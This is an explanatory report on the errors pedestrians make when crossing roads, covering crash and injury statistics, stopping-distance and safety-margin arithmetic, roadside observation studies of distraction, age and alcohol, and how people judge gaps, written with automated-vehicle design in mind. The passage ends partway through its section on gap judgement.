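# Pedestrian errors in crossing the road, and how human-driven and automated vehicles respond to them

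## How a road crossing succeeds or fails

A crossing error is an unintended mistake that a pedestrian makes when crossing a road. The person does not look, looks but misses a vehicle, or steps into a gap in the traffic that is too short. Many errors have no consequence because the gap happens to be long or a driver slows down. When an error puts someone in front of a moving vehicle, the outcome depends largely on how fast the vehicle is going and how soon it brakes. Until recently, a human driver controlled both. Many cars now also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent. A Level 4 automated vehicle, as defined by the engineering body SAE International, does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped district or a speed limit, and no human has to be ready to take over.

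About 274,000 pedestrians died on the world's roads in 2021, 23% of all road deaths, according to the World Health Organization's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* (2023), a summary of its global status report. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts total road deaths in 2025 at 1.16 million but gives no separate figure for pedestrians.

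*Pedestrians* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, reports that traffic crashes in the United States killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024 and injured an estimated 71,635. Pedestrians made up 18% of all traffic deaths. About three quarters of the pedestrian deaths happened in the dark, and 73% happened away from intersections. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a study for the association of state highway safety offices, projects 6,732 deaths for 2025, down 7% from the states' own 2024 count of 7,237. That count is about 2% higher than the federal one because some states include deaths in parking lots, deaths more than 30 days after the crash, or people on scooters.

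These totals include people who crossed correctly in front of a driver who did not stop, and people who were not crossing at all, so none of them is a count of crossing errors. Interstates and freeways account for 16.6% of the US deaths, and Jackson and colleagues note that the victims there include stranded motorists, road workers and tow truck drivers.

### The steps of a crossing

A crossing has several steps, and each can go wrong by itself. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) collected earlier studies' observations of people at the kerb and in the road to build a simulated pedestrian for training and testing automated vehicles (*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*).

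The pedestrian has to look for traffic. People nearing a crosswalk often slow down, pause or stop while they judge the distance and speed of approaching vehicles. This step fails if the person does not look, looks too late or looks in only one direction. It also fails if a parked van or darkness hides a car from someone who looks carefully.

Then the pedestrian has to judge whether the gap is long enough to cross before the vehicle arrives. People cross more often when the vehicle is more seconds away. But some studies find that, when the time to arrival is the same, people are more willing to cross in front of a faster vehicle, which suggests that they do not judge by time alone.

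Deciding to cross is a separate step from judging the gap, since a person can see that a gap is too short and take it anyway. Long waits make people accept shorter gaps. People also base the decision on what they expect the driver to do. Pedestrians start earlier in front of a vehicle that approaches slowly or stops well short of the crosswalk, because it seems to be yielding. The decision fails when the driver is not yielding, for instance when the driver has slowed down to look for an address.

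The walk itself fails when it takes longer than the person planned, because of a stumble, a dropped bag or a bad knee. Roads with several lanes make this worse. People tend to cross them in one go in light traffic, but in dense traffic they cross lane by lane and wait between lanes, so one crossing can require two or three new judgements. The person makes the later ones while standing in the road, sometimes with a stopped car blocking the view of the next lane.

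Finally, a pedestrian who notices the danger may make a correction by turning back to the kerb, running on or stepping backwards. The correction can come too late, or it can put the pedestrian in the vehicle's path, as when a driver steers to pass behind just as the pedestrian steps back.

Older models mostly treat crossing as a single decision to go or not to go. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the pedestrian chooses again every 0.3 seconds between stopping, walking, running and stepping back, and the legs take a further 0.35 seconds on average to respond to each change. The pedestrian can therefore take about 0.65 seconds to react to a danger that arises just after one choice, and a car at 50 km/h covers 9 m in that time. The modellers took both delays from laboratory research on human movement, and real delays at the roadside may well be longer, especially for someone looking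 at a phone. These delays show why a vehicle's response cannot depend on the pedestrian correcting the error.

### Error, violation and fault

All the failures above are unintended, whereas a crossing violation is a deliberate breach of a crossing rule, such as walking against the signal. The psychologist James Reason and colleagues made the same distinction for drivers in 1990. From a vehicle, an unintended failure and a violation often look the same.

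Errors and violations can occur separately or together. A person who crosses on red after checking that the road is empty for 200 m commits a violation but makes no error. A person who steps onto a marked crossing with the signal in their favour while looking at a phone makes an error but breaks no rule. Someone who runs across on red to catch a bus and fails to see a car in the second lane does both.

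For the approaching vehicle, the main difference is what the pedestrian will do next. Someone who walks out on purpose has usually seen the car, and will often hurry or leave room for it. Someone who has not looked will do neither, because they do not know the car is there. Crash records are a poor guide to this difference. The US classification that Jackson and colleagues use has a category for pedestrians who dash or dart into the road, which describes their movement but not whether they knew a vehicle was coming.

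Legal fault is a separate question, and the rules vary by country. A driver may be to blame for hitting a pedestrian who was not looking, if the pedestrian had the right of way or the driver was speeding. German law makes the keeper of a car liable for injuring a pedestrian even where the keeper did nothing wrong, although the pedestrian's own negligence can reduce the compensation. Fault matters to courts and insurers after a crash, but it is of little help in judging whether a vehicle responded well, because a vehicle with the right of way may still have had ample time to stop. Road safety policy has also moved away from focusing on fault. In a declaration adopted in July 2026, UN member states committed to the safe system approach, which WHO says starts by recognising that people will always make mistakes on the road, and designs roads, vehicles and speed limits so that the resulting crashes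 are survivable.

### Time gap, crossing time and safety margin

Whether a pedestrian gets across without any help from the driver is a matter of simple arithmetic in seconds. The time gap, which many researchers call time to arrival, is the number of seconds until the approaching vehicle reaches the pedestrian's crossing path at its present speed. A car 83 m away and travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) leaves a time gap of 6 s. The crossing time is the distance the pedestrian must cover divided by walking speed. The safety margin is what remains:

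safety margin = time gap − time the pedestrian needs to clear the vehicle's path

On a road 7 m wide with a car approaching in the far lane, a pedestrian has to cross the full width to get clear. At 1.4 m/s, an ordinary adult pace, the crossing takes 5 s, so a 6 s gap leaves a margin of 1 s. At 0.9 m/s, the pace of many older people, the crossing takes 7.8 s and the margin is −1.8 s. When the car arrives, the pedestrian is still 1.6 m short of the far kerb, in the middle of the car's lane. The same gap can therefore be safe for one person and dangerous for another, even if both judge the car's arrival perfectly.

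Small changes in the scene alter these figures. If the car is in the near lane, the slower walker has to clear only 3.5 m, which takes 3.9 s and leaves 2.1 s to spare in the same gap. If the faster walker takes a second to step off after seeing a 6 s gap, no margin remains. The safety margin is a forecast made when the pedestrian steps out, and it assumes that the car keeps its speed. Measures of how close an encounter came, such as time to collision, have to track what the pedestrian and the car then did.

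### How far a vehicle travels before it stops

A negative safety margin means that the vehicle has to do something. The distance it needs for a full stop has two parts. During the response time, the delay between the hazard becoming visible and the start of braking, the vehicle goes on at its old speed. After that it slows down. With speed v, response time t and deceleration a,

stopping distance = v·t + v²/2a

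Response distance is proportional to speed, and braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. The table assumes a response time of 1.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Response distance | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Smallest time gap that allows a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12.5 m | 5.0 m | 17.5 m | 2.1 s |
| 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 13.8 m | 34.6 m | 2.5 s |
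| 70 km/h | 29.2 m | 27.0 m | 56.2 m | 2.9 s |

The last column is the stopping distance divided by the speed, or t + v/2a. If a pedestrian comes into view when the vehicle is less than that time away, the driver or automated system cannot stop short of them by braking alone. On a wet road, where a might be 4 m/s², the figure for 50 km/h rises to 3.2 s.

A vehicle can often avoid a pedestrian by slowing to arrive later, without stopping. For the slower walker in the example, the car has to reach the crossing path 1.8 s later. The braking this takes depends on when it begins, even though the pedestrian's error is the same. If the car starts braking as the walker steps off, a steady deceleration of about 0.8 m/s² is enough, and passengers would hardly notice it. If the driver looks up 4 s later, the car has to brake firmly, at 3.5 m/s². After 5 s the car is 13.9 m away, almost exactly its braking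 distance at 7 m/s², and any further delay means a collision unless someone swerves or runs.

### Impact speed and injury

Braking too late to prevent contact still lowers the impact speed, which largely determines how badly the pedestrian is hurt. The most recent US estimate of this relationship comes from *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024), a study at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It covers 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022 in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a person aged 16 or over. Investigators had reconstructed the impact speeds from evidence such as event recorders and how far the pedestrian was thrown. Because severe crashes were overrepresented in the sample, Monfort and Mueller weighted the cases to match the national distribution of injuries.

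A pedestrian's risk of serious injury or death rises steeply with impact speed. According to figures that accompany IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a pedestrian hit at 20 mph (32 km/h) has an 18% chance of a serious injury, such as a broken bone that pierces the skin, and a 1% chance of dying. At 35 mph (56 km/h) the chances are 67% and 19%, and at 50 mph (80 km/h) the risk of death exceeds 80%. Road safety researchers often treat a 10% risk of serious injury as the limit of a safe impact, and Monfort and Mueller place that limit at 15 mph (24 km/h).

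The risk of injury also depends on the vehicle's shape and the pedestrian's age. As impact speed increases from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rises from 9% to 52% for a car of median height, and from 11% to 91% for a median pickup, whose bonnet edge is 33 cm higher and strikes nearer the chest. The risk of death showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. At the sample's average impact speed of 43 km/h, the study's formula gives an 80-year-old about a two in three risk of serious injury, and a 42-year-old less than two in five. Older pedestrians, who often need longer gaps to cross, are therefore also more likely to be seriously injured if they are hit.

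Estimates of the speed at which a pedestrian has a 10% risk of death range from 39 km/h in an earlier US study of crashes from the 1990s to 50 km/h in Monfort and Mueller and 56 km/h in German data. The first two nearly agree on the speed for a 50% risk (65 and 68 km/h). Monfort and Mueller's study has 202 cases, so the low end of its curve for deaths is uncertain. It also misses light bumps that nobody reports to the police, which probably makes low speeds look somewhat more dangerous than they are, and it leaves out children, whose heads are closer to the height of a bonnet. The steep rise in risk between about 30 and 60 km/h is the dependable part of the curves.

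Cruder evidence also supports this. Jackson and colleagues tabulate US crashes by type. The pedestrian died in 1.1% of crashes with a turning vehicle, 11.9% of those where the vehicle was not turning, and 56.7% of those where the pedestrian was crossing an expressway.

A car braking steadily loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance. From 50 km/h, it is still doing 35 km/h halfway through. If a pedestrian appears at distance d, too close for the car to stop but far enough away for it to begin braking, the impact speed is √(v² − 2a(d − v·t)), where v is the car's initial speed, a its deceleration and t the response time. If a pedestrian appears 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h and the response time is 1.5 s, the car hits the pedestrian at 42 km/h, where the risk of serious injury is a little over one in three. With a response time of 0.5 s, the car stops after 20.7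 m. A car travelling at 30 km/h would stop in time even with the slower response.

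## Listing the errors a vehicle must expect

Pedestrians can make errors at every step of a crossing, but some errors are much more common than others, and some give an approaching vehicle more warning. To rank them, a designer has to rely on police reports, questionnaires and roadside observation, each of which distorts the picture in its own way.

Police crash codes record what contributed to a crash, so they tend to assign blame. A pedestrian who has died cannot dispute the driver's account. The New York City Department of Transportation's *Distraction Shouldn't Be Deadly* (2019) reviewed 856 written accounts of fatal pedestrian crashes and noted that they rely largely on what drivers said. Crash records also omit errors that did not lead to a crash.

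Questionnaires can cover those errors, but they rely on self-reports. In a survey for *Distraction and Attitudes Towards Safe Pedestrian Behaviour*, a report commissioned by Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, 30% of people aged 18 to 30 said that they texted or went online at risky levels while crossing. Tang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A study exploring predictors of cell phone use while walking among adolescents*, asked 4,082 Shanghai pupils to rate how often they used a phone while walking. The pupils may have understated their use because they knew which answer their school would like.

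Video and roadside observers record pedestrians, most of whom do not know they are being counted. They capture movement but not intent, so a coder who watches someone step out on red cannot tell whether that person had seen the car. Even simple categories involve guesses. MinnPost's *Some smartphone distractions are more dangerous for pedestrians than others, study finds* (2020) notes that observers counted people with headphones as listening to music, although some may have been on a call or walking in silence. A vehicle's cameras have the same limitation, so video is probably the best guide to the information an automated vehicle will have.

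### Four counts at the roadside

In *Distractions or long waits?* (Miladi, Waygood and colleagues, 2025), trained students observed 4,711 pedestrians at 24 intersections with traffic lights, 12 in Montreal and 12 in Quebec City. The students noted phones, headphones, companions, where each person looked before crossing, and the signal at the person's first and last step. They worked in three-hour daytime sessions and did not record whether a vehicle was approaching.

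For *Using Infrastructure to Boost Safety in a PNT World*, Haddad and Bhat (2025) ran cameras for 54 days at two signalised intersections in Austin, Texas. Coders logged 20,995 crossings and 3,124 interactions between a pedestrian and a vehicle from more than 1,000 hours of video. The analysis uses the 17,251 crossings and 2,767 interactions with complete records. Most crossings were at an intersection near the University of Texas, and 86% of the pedestrians looked like young adults.

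For *Investigating Unsafe Pedestrian Behavior at Urban Road Midblock Crossings Using Machine Learning* (2026), engineers at Alexandria University and elsewhere filmed about 2,400 people, only at peak hours, at two mid-block sites on a busy, fast road in Alexandria, Egypt. Pedestrians there could use a footbridge, and the engineers classed those who crossed the carriageway instead as crossing illegally.

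The largest sample is from Changsha, China. *Validity across four common street-crossing distraction indicators to predict pedestrian safety* (Ning, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses 240 hours of video from 20 intersections. It covers 25,436 adults, all of whom looked 20 or older.

The frequencies in the list below come from these counts and from a smaller count by New York City officials at three intersections in Queens. For some movements, the list also draws on PedAnalyze's *Pedestrian Archetypes*, a catalogue that describes how risky types of pedestrian behave but gives no frequencies.

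| Behaviour | How often observers recorded it | Who does it, and when | What a driver or sensor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking at traffic before crossing | 63% in Montreal, 53% in Quebec City (Miladi and colleagues) | Most people at signals; people who text look less than others | Head direction, at close range; a glance does not prove that the person noticed the vehicle |
| Using a phone | 1.8% in Austin (Haddad and Bhat), 11% in Changsha (Ning and colleagues), 13% in Queens (New York City Department of Transportation) | Adults under 30 report it most | Bent head, hand held in front of the body, slower walk |
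| Wearing headphones | 17% in Montreal, 15% in Quebec City (Miladi and colleagues) | The most common distraction in Montreal; in Quebec City, walking with someone was slightly more common | Large headphones, but rarely earbuds |
| Starting on red | 8% in Montreal, 29% in Quebec City (Miladi and colleagues) | Men slightly more than women; more often after long waits and on narrow roads | A person at the kerb scanning the traffic while the vehicle has a green light |
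| Crossing away from a crossing | 80% at the two Alexandria sites (Alexandria engineers) | Men and women equally; 95% of people aged 40 to 60 | A person at the roadside or median with no signal or marking nearby |
| Emerging from behind an obstacle | No rate | People getting out of parked cars, loading them or walking between them | Nothing, or a head or feet, until the person clears the obstacle |
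| Running | 7.2% in Austin (Haddad and Bhat) | Joggers as well as people in a hurry | Fast movement towards the kerb |
| Stopping or turning back halfway | No rate | People who hesitate, trip or drop something | Pauses, half-steps, a sudden change of direction |
| Following a group | 10% crossed in a group in Austin, 39% in Alexandria | Pairs and families; others who join a crowd | Several people close together, some with their eyes on the person in front |
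| Crossing while drunk | No rate | Probably most common late in the evening | Swaying, stumbling, a wandering path |

A behaviour with no reported rate may still be common. A camera mounted above a junction can often see a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from the driver, so none of the four counts shows how often occlusion occurred. Occlusion may overlap with signal violations, since Miladi and colleagues found that the odds of starting to cross on red were 4.5 times as high on streets with parking lanes.

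The figures for phone use differ partly because the studies define it differently. The Austin coders counted only people who were visibly busy with a phone and paid little attention to the road, while the observers in Queens counted anyone who looked at or handled a device. The Austin definition is more relevant to a vehicle that has to decide whether someone is aware of it, but the 1.8% figure may miss people whose phones were too small to make out.

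Walking in a group has no consistent effect on how often pedestrians break the rules. In Austin, 5.9% of people in groups committed a violation, against 8.4% of people alone. In Alexandria, 81% of people alone, 78% of pairs and 80% of larger groups crossed illegally, although the engineers there conclude that small groups encourage risk. Haddad, Podnar and colleagues review earlier fieldwork in *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*. They report that groups of three or more committed more violations in some studies, and that people who saw others break a rule were more likely to do so themselves. When one person steps out, a vehicle should therefore allow for a second who has not checked the road.

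### Waiting and the red signal

In Montreal, pedestrians mostly get a walk signal automatically, alongside parallel traffic, and those who obeyed the signals waited 33 seconds on average. In Quebec City, pedestrians usually have to press a button to get their own phase at the end of the signal cycle, and those who obeyed waited 45 seconds on average. In Montreal, 4% of pedestrians made the whole crossing on red, compared with 26% in Quebec City.

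Miladi and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of a behaviour while the other factors stayed fixed. When the wait was shorter than 30 seconds, the odds of starting on red were about a quarter of those at longer waits, and the odds of crossing entirely on red were about a tenth. People holding a phone had 38% lower odds of starting on red. People who looked at the traffic had 5.7 times the odds of those who didn't, probably because they were looking for a gap.

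Miladi and colleagues suggest that people with phones know their attention is divided and so rely more on the signal, or that a phone makes a long wait easier to bear. Both are guesses, since nobody interviewed the pedestrians.

The exact odds may be unreliable because the model treats thousands of people as independent observations although they came from only 24 places. Some results also look implausible. For example, the odds of starting on red were 21 times as high on three-lane roads as on four-lane ones. After adjustment for waiting and road layout, the odds were still 15 times as high in Quebec City as in Montreal, so local habit or some other feature of the signals probably matters too. The effect of waiting is more credible because earlier studies of signal timing found effects in the same direction.

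In Alexandria, people who illegally crossed the carriageway waited less than 5 seconds on average before stepping out. Their crossing took 34.5 seconds, compared with 44.6 seconds by footbridge, so they saved time and avoided the stairs. Researchers trained machine learning models to tell legal from illegal crossings, and the best did so very accurately. But these models relied most on crossing time, which depends on whether the person takes the bridge. A vehicle that has to predict this before the person steps out doesn't have that information.

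In Austin, pedestrians broke a rule in 8.1% of crossings, by crossing against the signal or outside a crosswalk. The rate was 9.1% for men and 6.2% for women, and 15.6% for runners and 7.6% for walkers. It was highest at dawn and late at night, at around 20%, compared with 5.5% in the afternoon. The rate was 21% for people with visible signs of homelessness, although coders had to infer homelessness from clothing and belongings.

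Most of these violators seem to have checked the road, since a vehicle was present in 8% of their crossings, half the share among pedestrians who followed the rules. But when a vehicle was present, the driver failed to yield in 35% of cases, compared with 12% when the pedestrian followed the rules. The 35% figure comes from only about 115 encounters.

A pedestrian who has waited a long time at a narrow road and keeps looking at the traffic is likely to cross while a vehicle has a green light, but will usually have seen the vehicle. A pedestrian absorbed in a phone is more likely to wait for the signal to change, but may then step out without noticing a vehicle turning across the crosswalk.

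### Four ways of measuring distraction

To link distraction to danger, researchers first have to decide how to measure distraction. Ning and colleagues timed each distraction and compared four measures: the total time a pedestrian was distracted while crossing, the share of the crossing time spent distracted, the duration of the longest distraction, and the number of distractions. If a person takes 12 seconds to cross and looks at a phone once for 2 seconds and once for 4, the four values are 6 seconds, 50%, 4 seconds and 2.

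About a third of the adults filmed in Changsha were distracted. Talking to another pedestrian was the most common distraction, at 19.6%, followed by phone use at 11.1% and eating, drinking or smoking at 2.1%. The team then tested how well each measure predicted near-crashes, walking speed and how often people looked left and right. In a near-crash, either the pedestrian or a vehicle had to move quickly to avoid a collision. Nobody was hit in the 240 hours of video.

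The comparison used Harrell's C statistic. For near-crashes, C is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a person who had a near-crash than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The team started with models that contained nine other factors, such as age, sex, road width and whether the person crossed on red, and measured how much C rose when they added distraction.

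When all types of distraction were combined, the duration of the longest single distraction best predicted near-crashes and looking. It raised C by about 0.03 for each, so the model ranked roughly three more pairs in a hundred correctly. Total duration best predicted walking speed, with a gain of 0.011. For phones alone, the longest distraction was still the best predictor of near-crashes, but it added only 0.005, and total duration was a better predictor of looking.

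The longest distraction may predict best because one long look at a screen leaves no chance to notice a change in the traffic, and a car at 50 km/h covers 56 m in 4 seconds. The ranking is uncertain, because the gains for near-crashes ranged only from 0.027 to 0.032 across the four measures, with margins of error much wider than that range. C measures how well a model sorts people, not how much risk each second of distraction adds. The longest distraction is also more practical for a vehicle to use, because a camera can time a person's current look at a phone as it happens, while the total time distracted is known only once the crossing is over.

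### What phones do to a crossing

Simmons, Caird and colleagues pooled 14 experiments with 872 participants in a 2020 meta-analysis. According to BMJ's summary, *Findings show higher rates of 'near misses'*, texting had the worst effects. People who texted looked left and right significantly less often and had moderately higher rates of collisions and close calls. People talking on the phone started crossing slightly later and missed a few more safe opportunities to cross. Music had no measurable effect on any of these. Caird told Rapaport, a reporter for Reuters Health, that phone use reduces safety more when it takes a person's eyes off the traffic.

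Some phone tasks also slow people down. A meta-analysis, *The effect of mobile phone task and age on gait*, found that texting and reading reduced walking speed but that calling and dialling did not. Miladi and colleagues cite street measurements of 1.57 m/s for pedestrians on average and 1.38 m/s for those with a phone. At those speeds, a 14 m crossing takes 8.9 and 10.1 seconds, so the phone user has about 1.2 seconds less safety margin. A phone user at 1.38 m/s is still much faster than many older people.

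In many of these experiments, people crossed a virtual road after a researcher told them to use a phone. They could not be hurt and could not choose a quieter moment to text. People can adjust on real streets, where the evidence is mixed. *Cognitively Demanding Object Negotiation While Walking and Texting* cites earlier fieldwork in which texting pedestrians were 3.9 times as likely to show at least one unsafe behaviour, such as not looking both ways. The studies that Haddad and colleagues reviewed mostly agree that people who text look around less and stray outside the crosswalk more often, but several found no increase in crossing against the signal. In Austin, phone users broke the rules less often than others (5.3% against 8.1%).

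### Phones in crash records

Phones rarely appear in the records of serious crashes, which suggests that they don't have a large effect on them. New York City officials found phone or device use in one to twelve pedestrian deaths a year across the United States from 2010 to 2015, at most 0.2% of the total. In the city's own 856 narratives for 2014 to 2017, they found two cases, one person who was texting and another who was reaching for a dropped device. In 112 of the deaths in those years, a driver had failed to yield to a pedestrian with the right of way.

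Other counts are higher. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission reported that 10% of the state's pedestrian deaths from 2012 to 2016 involved a distracted pedestrian and 25% involved a distracted driver. Its figures come from the same federal fatal-crash database as New York's national figures. Washington's category includes every kind of distraction, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Differences in how thoroughly officers record distraction probably contribute.

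Researchers at Bellevue Hospital in New York found that 7.7% of 1,075 injured pedestrians had been using an electronic device when they were hit, and 3.5% had been using a mobile phone. Tang and colleagues report a much stronger link from their own earlier case-crossover study, which compared what people did just before an injury with what the same people did at other times. The odds of a road injury were three times as high when people were using a phone while walking.

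These results are hard to reconcile. If one pedestrian in ten were using a phone and this tripled their risk, about a quarter of injured pedestrians would have been using one. The Bellevue data are from 2008 to 2011, when fewer people had smartphones, and some patients may not have admitted to phone use, but 3.5% is still far below a quarter. International trends also suggest caution about blaming phones. Hurd (2026), in *If Phones Are Killing Pedestrians, Why Is It Only Happening in America?*, points out that pedestrian deaths fell in Western Europe and Japan while phones spread there too.

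The low figures also have weaknesses. Officers cannot easily tell whether a dead pedestrian was looking at a screen, and New York City's officials accept that the records probably understate device use. The city's observers also counted phone use at three signalised intersections, whereas most US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and away from intersections. Comparing the 13% of pedestrians who looked at a device in Queens with the 0.2% of deaths linked to device use therefore does not show that phones are harmless. Texting probably raises the risk of being hit, but by less than simulator studies suggest, and it accounts for a small share of deaths.

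### Children

Most roadside counts include few children. Miladi and colleagues observed 67 who looked younger than about 12, Haddad and Bhat included 39 people under 18 in their analysis, and Ning and colleagues left out everyone under 20, partly because it is hard to get parents' consent in the street. The children in Montreal and Quebec City had much lower odds of starting to cross on red than older people, but many were probably with an adult. A US study that Haddad and colleagues cite found children and adolescents more likely to cross against the signal.

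Children's typical errors have less to do with rules. They run after a ball or a friend, stop without warning, or come out between parked cars that hide them completely. In simulators, they find it harder to cross even without a distraction, and young children are still learning to judge gaps. PedAnalyze treats a child's presence alone as a warning, because children often do nothing distinctive before they step out. A vehicle should therefore recognise children by size and expect them to dash out, without waiting for signs that they will.

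Phone use is a further source of error among teenagers. At Bellevue, 10.4% of injured pedestrians aged 7 to 17 had been using a device, compared with 7.7% of all patients. The child-safety charity Safe Kids Worldwide (2013) cites an estimate of 1,496 emergency visits by under-21s in the United States for phone-related pedestrian injuries from 2004 to 2010, or about 210 a year. Stavrinos and Pope, in *Distracted Walking, Bicycling, and Driving*, concluded from a meta-analysis that mobile devices make young people less safe on the road, but rated the evidence on pedestrians as low in quality.

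### Older pedestrians

Older people often start crossing on green but run out of time. In Montreal and Quebec City, the odds of finishing on red after starting on green were 3.7 times as high for pedestrians over about 65 as for other adults, and 4.8 times as high as for teenagers and young adults. Quebec City generally allows just enough time to cross at 1.2 m/s, which is 12.5 seconds on a 15 m road. Someone walking at 0.9 m/s is still 3.75 m from the kerb, about one lane's width, when the time runs out. A vehicle that gets a green light must therefore check the whole crosswalk before it moves.

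Some older people also process what they see more slowly. Bennett (2023), in *The relationship between cognitive functioning and street-crossing behaviours*, reviewed nine studies and found that slower processing and poorer visual attention predicted unsafe crossing, but general planning ability mostly did not. Older pedestrians who fear a fall may also watch the ground, so a bent head does not always mean that someone is looking at a phone. Drivers may add to the risk. In Austin, they failed to yield to 23% of people who looked over 40, compared with 12% of young adults, though the coders had no separate category for people over 65.

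### Drunk pedestrians

None of the roadside counts recorded alcohol. It is one of the best-documented factors in pedestrian deaths because investigators can test blood. NHTSA's yearly figures have long shown that about three in ten pedestrians killed in the United States had a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, the drink-driving limit in most states. These figures don't show how often drunk people cross badly, since nobody knows how many drunk people cross the road. They also don't separate the effect of alcohol from the effects of darkness and fast roads. Some of the late-night violations in Austin may have involved drinkers, but the roads were also emptier then, which makes crossing on red more tempting for anyone.

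Alcohol impairs balance as well as judgement. PedAnalyze lists stumbling, falling, crawling and dancing among the behaviours of drunk pedestrians, and notes that drunk people behave differently from sober ones when they cross away from a crosswalk. A sober person crossing there has usually judged a gap and will keep to a fairly direct path, whereas a drunk person may have seen the vehicle and still drift into its lane, stop in front of it or fall. Designers therefore cannot assume that eye contact makes the crossing safe, and must make sure the vehicle recognises a person sitting or lying in the road.

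## Estimating which gaps people will misjudge

Roadside counts don't capture misjudged gaps. A camera can show that someone stepped out four seconds ahead of a car, but not how much time the person thought they had. To study these errors, researchers show people an approaching car in a simulator or on video, ask whether they would cross, and compare the answers with the time actually available.

### How fast an approaching car grows in the eye

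A person at the kerb has no direct reading of a car's speed. The eye receives an image that gets bigger as the car comes nearer, and psychologists call this growth looming. A car of width W at distance D fills an angle of about W/D in the eye, measured in radians. If the car approaches at a steady speed v, that angle grows at the rate W·v/D². The distance equals the speed times the time gap T, so the growth rate becomes

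looming ≈ W/(v·T²)

A faster car looms faster than a slower one at the same distance, but more slowly at the same time gap, because it is farther away. For example, a car 1.8 m wide and 4 s from the crossing path is 36 m away at 20 mph (32 km/h) and looms at about 0.0126 radians per second. At 40 mph (64 km/h) it is 72 m away and looms half as fast, at about 0.0063 radians per second. A pedestrian who judges by looming alone will feel less threatened by the faster car, although both cars would arrive at the same time and the faster one would do far more harm.

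The eye receives enough information to judge the time gap correctly. Dividing the car's visual angle by its growth rate gives D/v, which is the time gap, whatever the car's size or speed. Psychologists call this ratio tau, and David Lee proposed in 1976 that drivers use it to control their braking. But a person's estimate of tau is only as accurate as their perception of the angle and its growth rate, which are both very small. In *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, people watching simulated traffic from the roadside could only just distinguish arrival times that differed by 0.74 s (24%) and speeds that differed by 18 km/h (38%). Many crossings have a safety margin of about a second, so an error too small to notice can use up most of it.

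### More people cross in front of faster cars

*Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2022) analysed an experiment with 60 people aged 19 to 34 at the University of Leeds. Participants stood in a room with a street projected around them and could walk across its single 3.5 m lane. Two cars approached at the same steady speed of 25, 30 or 35 mph (40, 48 or 56 km/h), with a gap of 2 to 5 s between them. Participants crossed between the cars if they felt comfortable and safe. Each made 72 decisions, and 4,270 trials in total were usable.

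The table gives the share of trials in which people crossed. The last two columns show that share multiplied by the proportion of crossings in which the person had not reached the far kerb when the second car arrived.

| Time gap | Crossed, 25 mph | Crossed, 35 mph | Still in the lane, 25 mph | Still in the lane, 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 s | 24% | 28% | 19% | 25% |
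| 4 s | 45% | 59% | 7% | 10% |
| 5 s | 69% | 83% | 2% | 1% |

People misjudged the 3 s gap most often. Hardly anyone took the 2 s gap, and almost everyone who took the 5 s gap got across in time. About a quarter of people took the 3 s gap, and they needed 3.2 s on average to cross. People therefore seem to misjudge gaps equal to or just shorter than their crossing time, so the dangerous gaps should be longer on a wider road or for a slower walker. People in the lane were not always in the car's path, because the car took up only 1.95 m of the lane's 3.5 m width.

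People walked a little faster when the gap was short, but they did not walk faster in front of faster cars. With a 4 s gap, the average safety margin fell from 0.38 s at 25 mph to 0.29 s at 35 mph.

The speed effect is larger when the speeds differ more. Theisen, Schießl and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrians' road-crossing decisions*, showed 135 people aged 18 to 80 videos of a car approaching at 20, 40 or 60 km/h, and asked them to press one key to cross and another to wait. When the car was 5 s away, 76% chose to cross if it was travelling at 60 km/h and 34% if it was travelling at 20 km/h. They watched at home on their own computers, so a wrong choice put them in no danger.

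Simulated traffic may make people bolder than real traffic does, but the midpoint of the Leeds curve looks realistic. *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates* (Petzoldt, 2014) cites a 1955 observation of a real road where about half of pedestrians accepted a gap of 4 to 5 s and almost nobody accepted 2.5 s or less.

Some field studies seem to contradict the speed effect, probably because they measure gaps in distance rather than time. When a car is 40 m away, a higher speed leaves less time to cross and fewer people go, whereas a car that is 4 s away is farther off at a higher speed and more people go. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026), a study of people crossing in front of automated trucks, lists seven studies in its literature review as finding that fewer people crossed as vehicles went faster, but one of them, Petzoldt's, found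 the opposite at equal time gaps. A designer who uses a published gap acceptance curve has to check whether the study held distance or time constant.

### Distance, misjudged time or looming

People seem to judge gaps mainly by the vehicle's distance, but they also take some account of its time of arrival. *Crossing roads safely*, a study of simulated crossings by people aged 30 to 45, 60 to 69 and over 75, concluded that all three groups relied mainly on distance and less on time of arrival. In the Leeds data, 28% of people crossed in front of a car 47 m away at 35 mph, and 45% crossed in front of a car 45 m away at 25 mph. Distance alone cannot explain this difference, because the cars were almost equally far away, but the slower one would have taken about a second longer to arrive.

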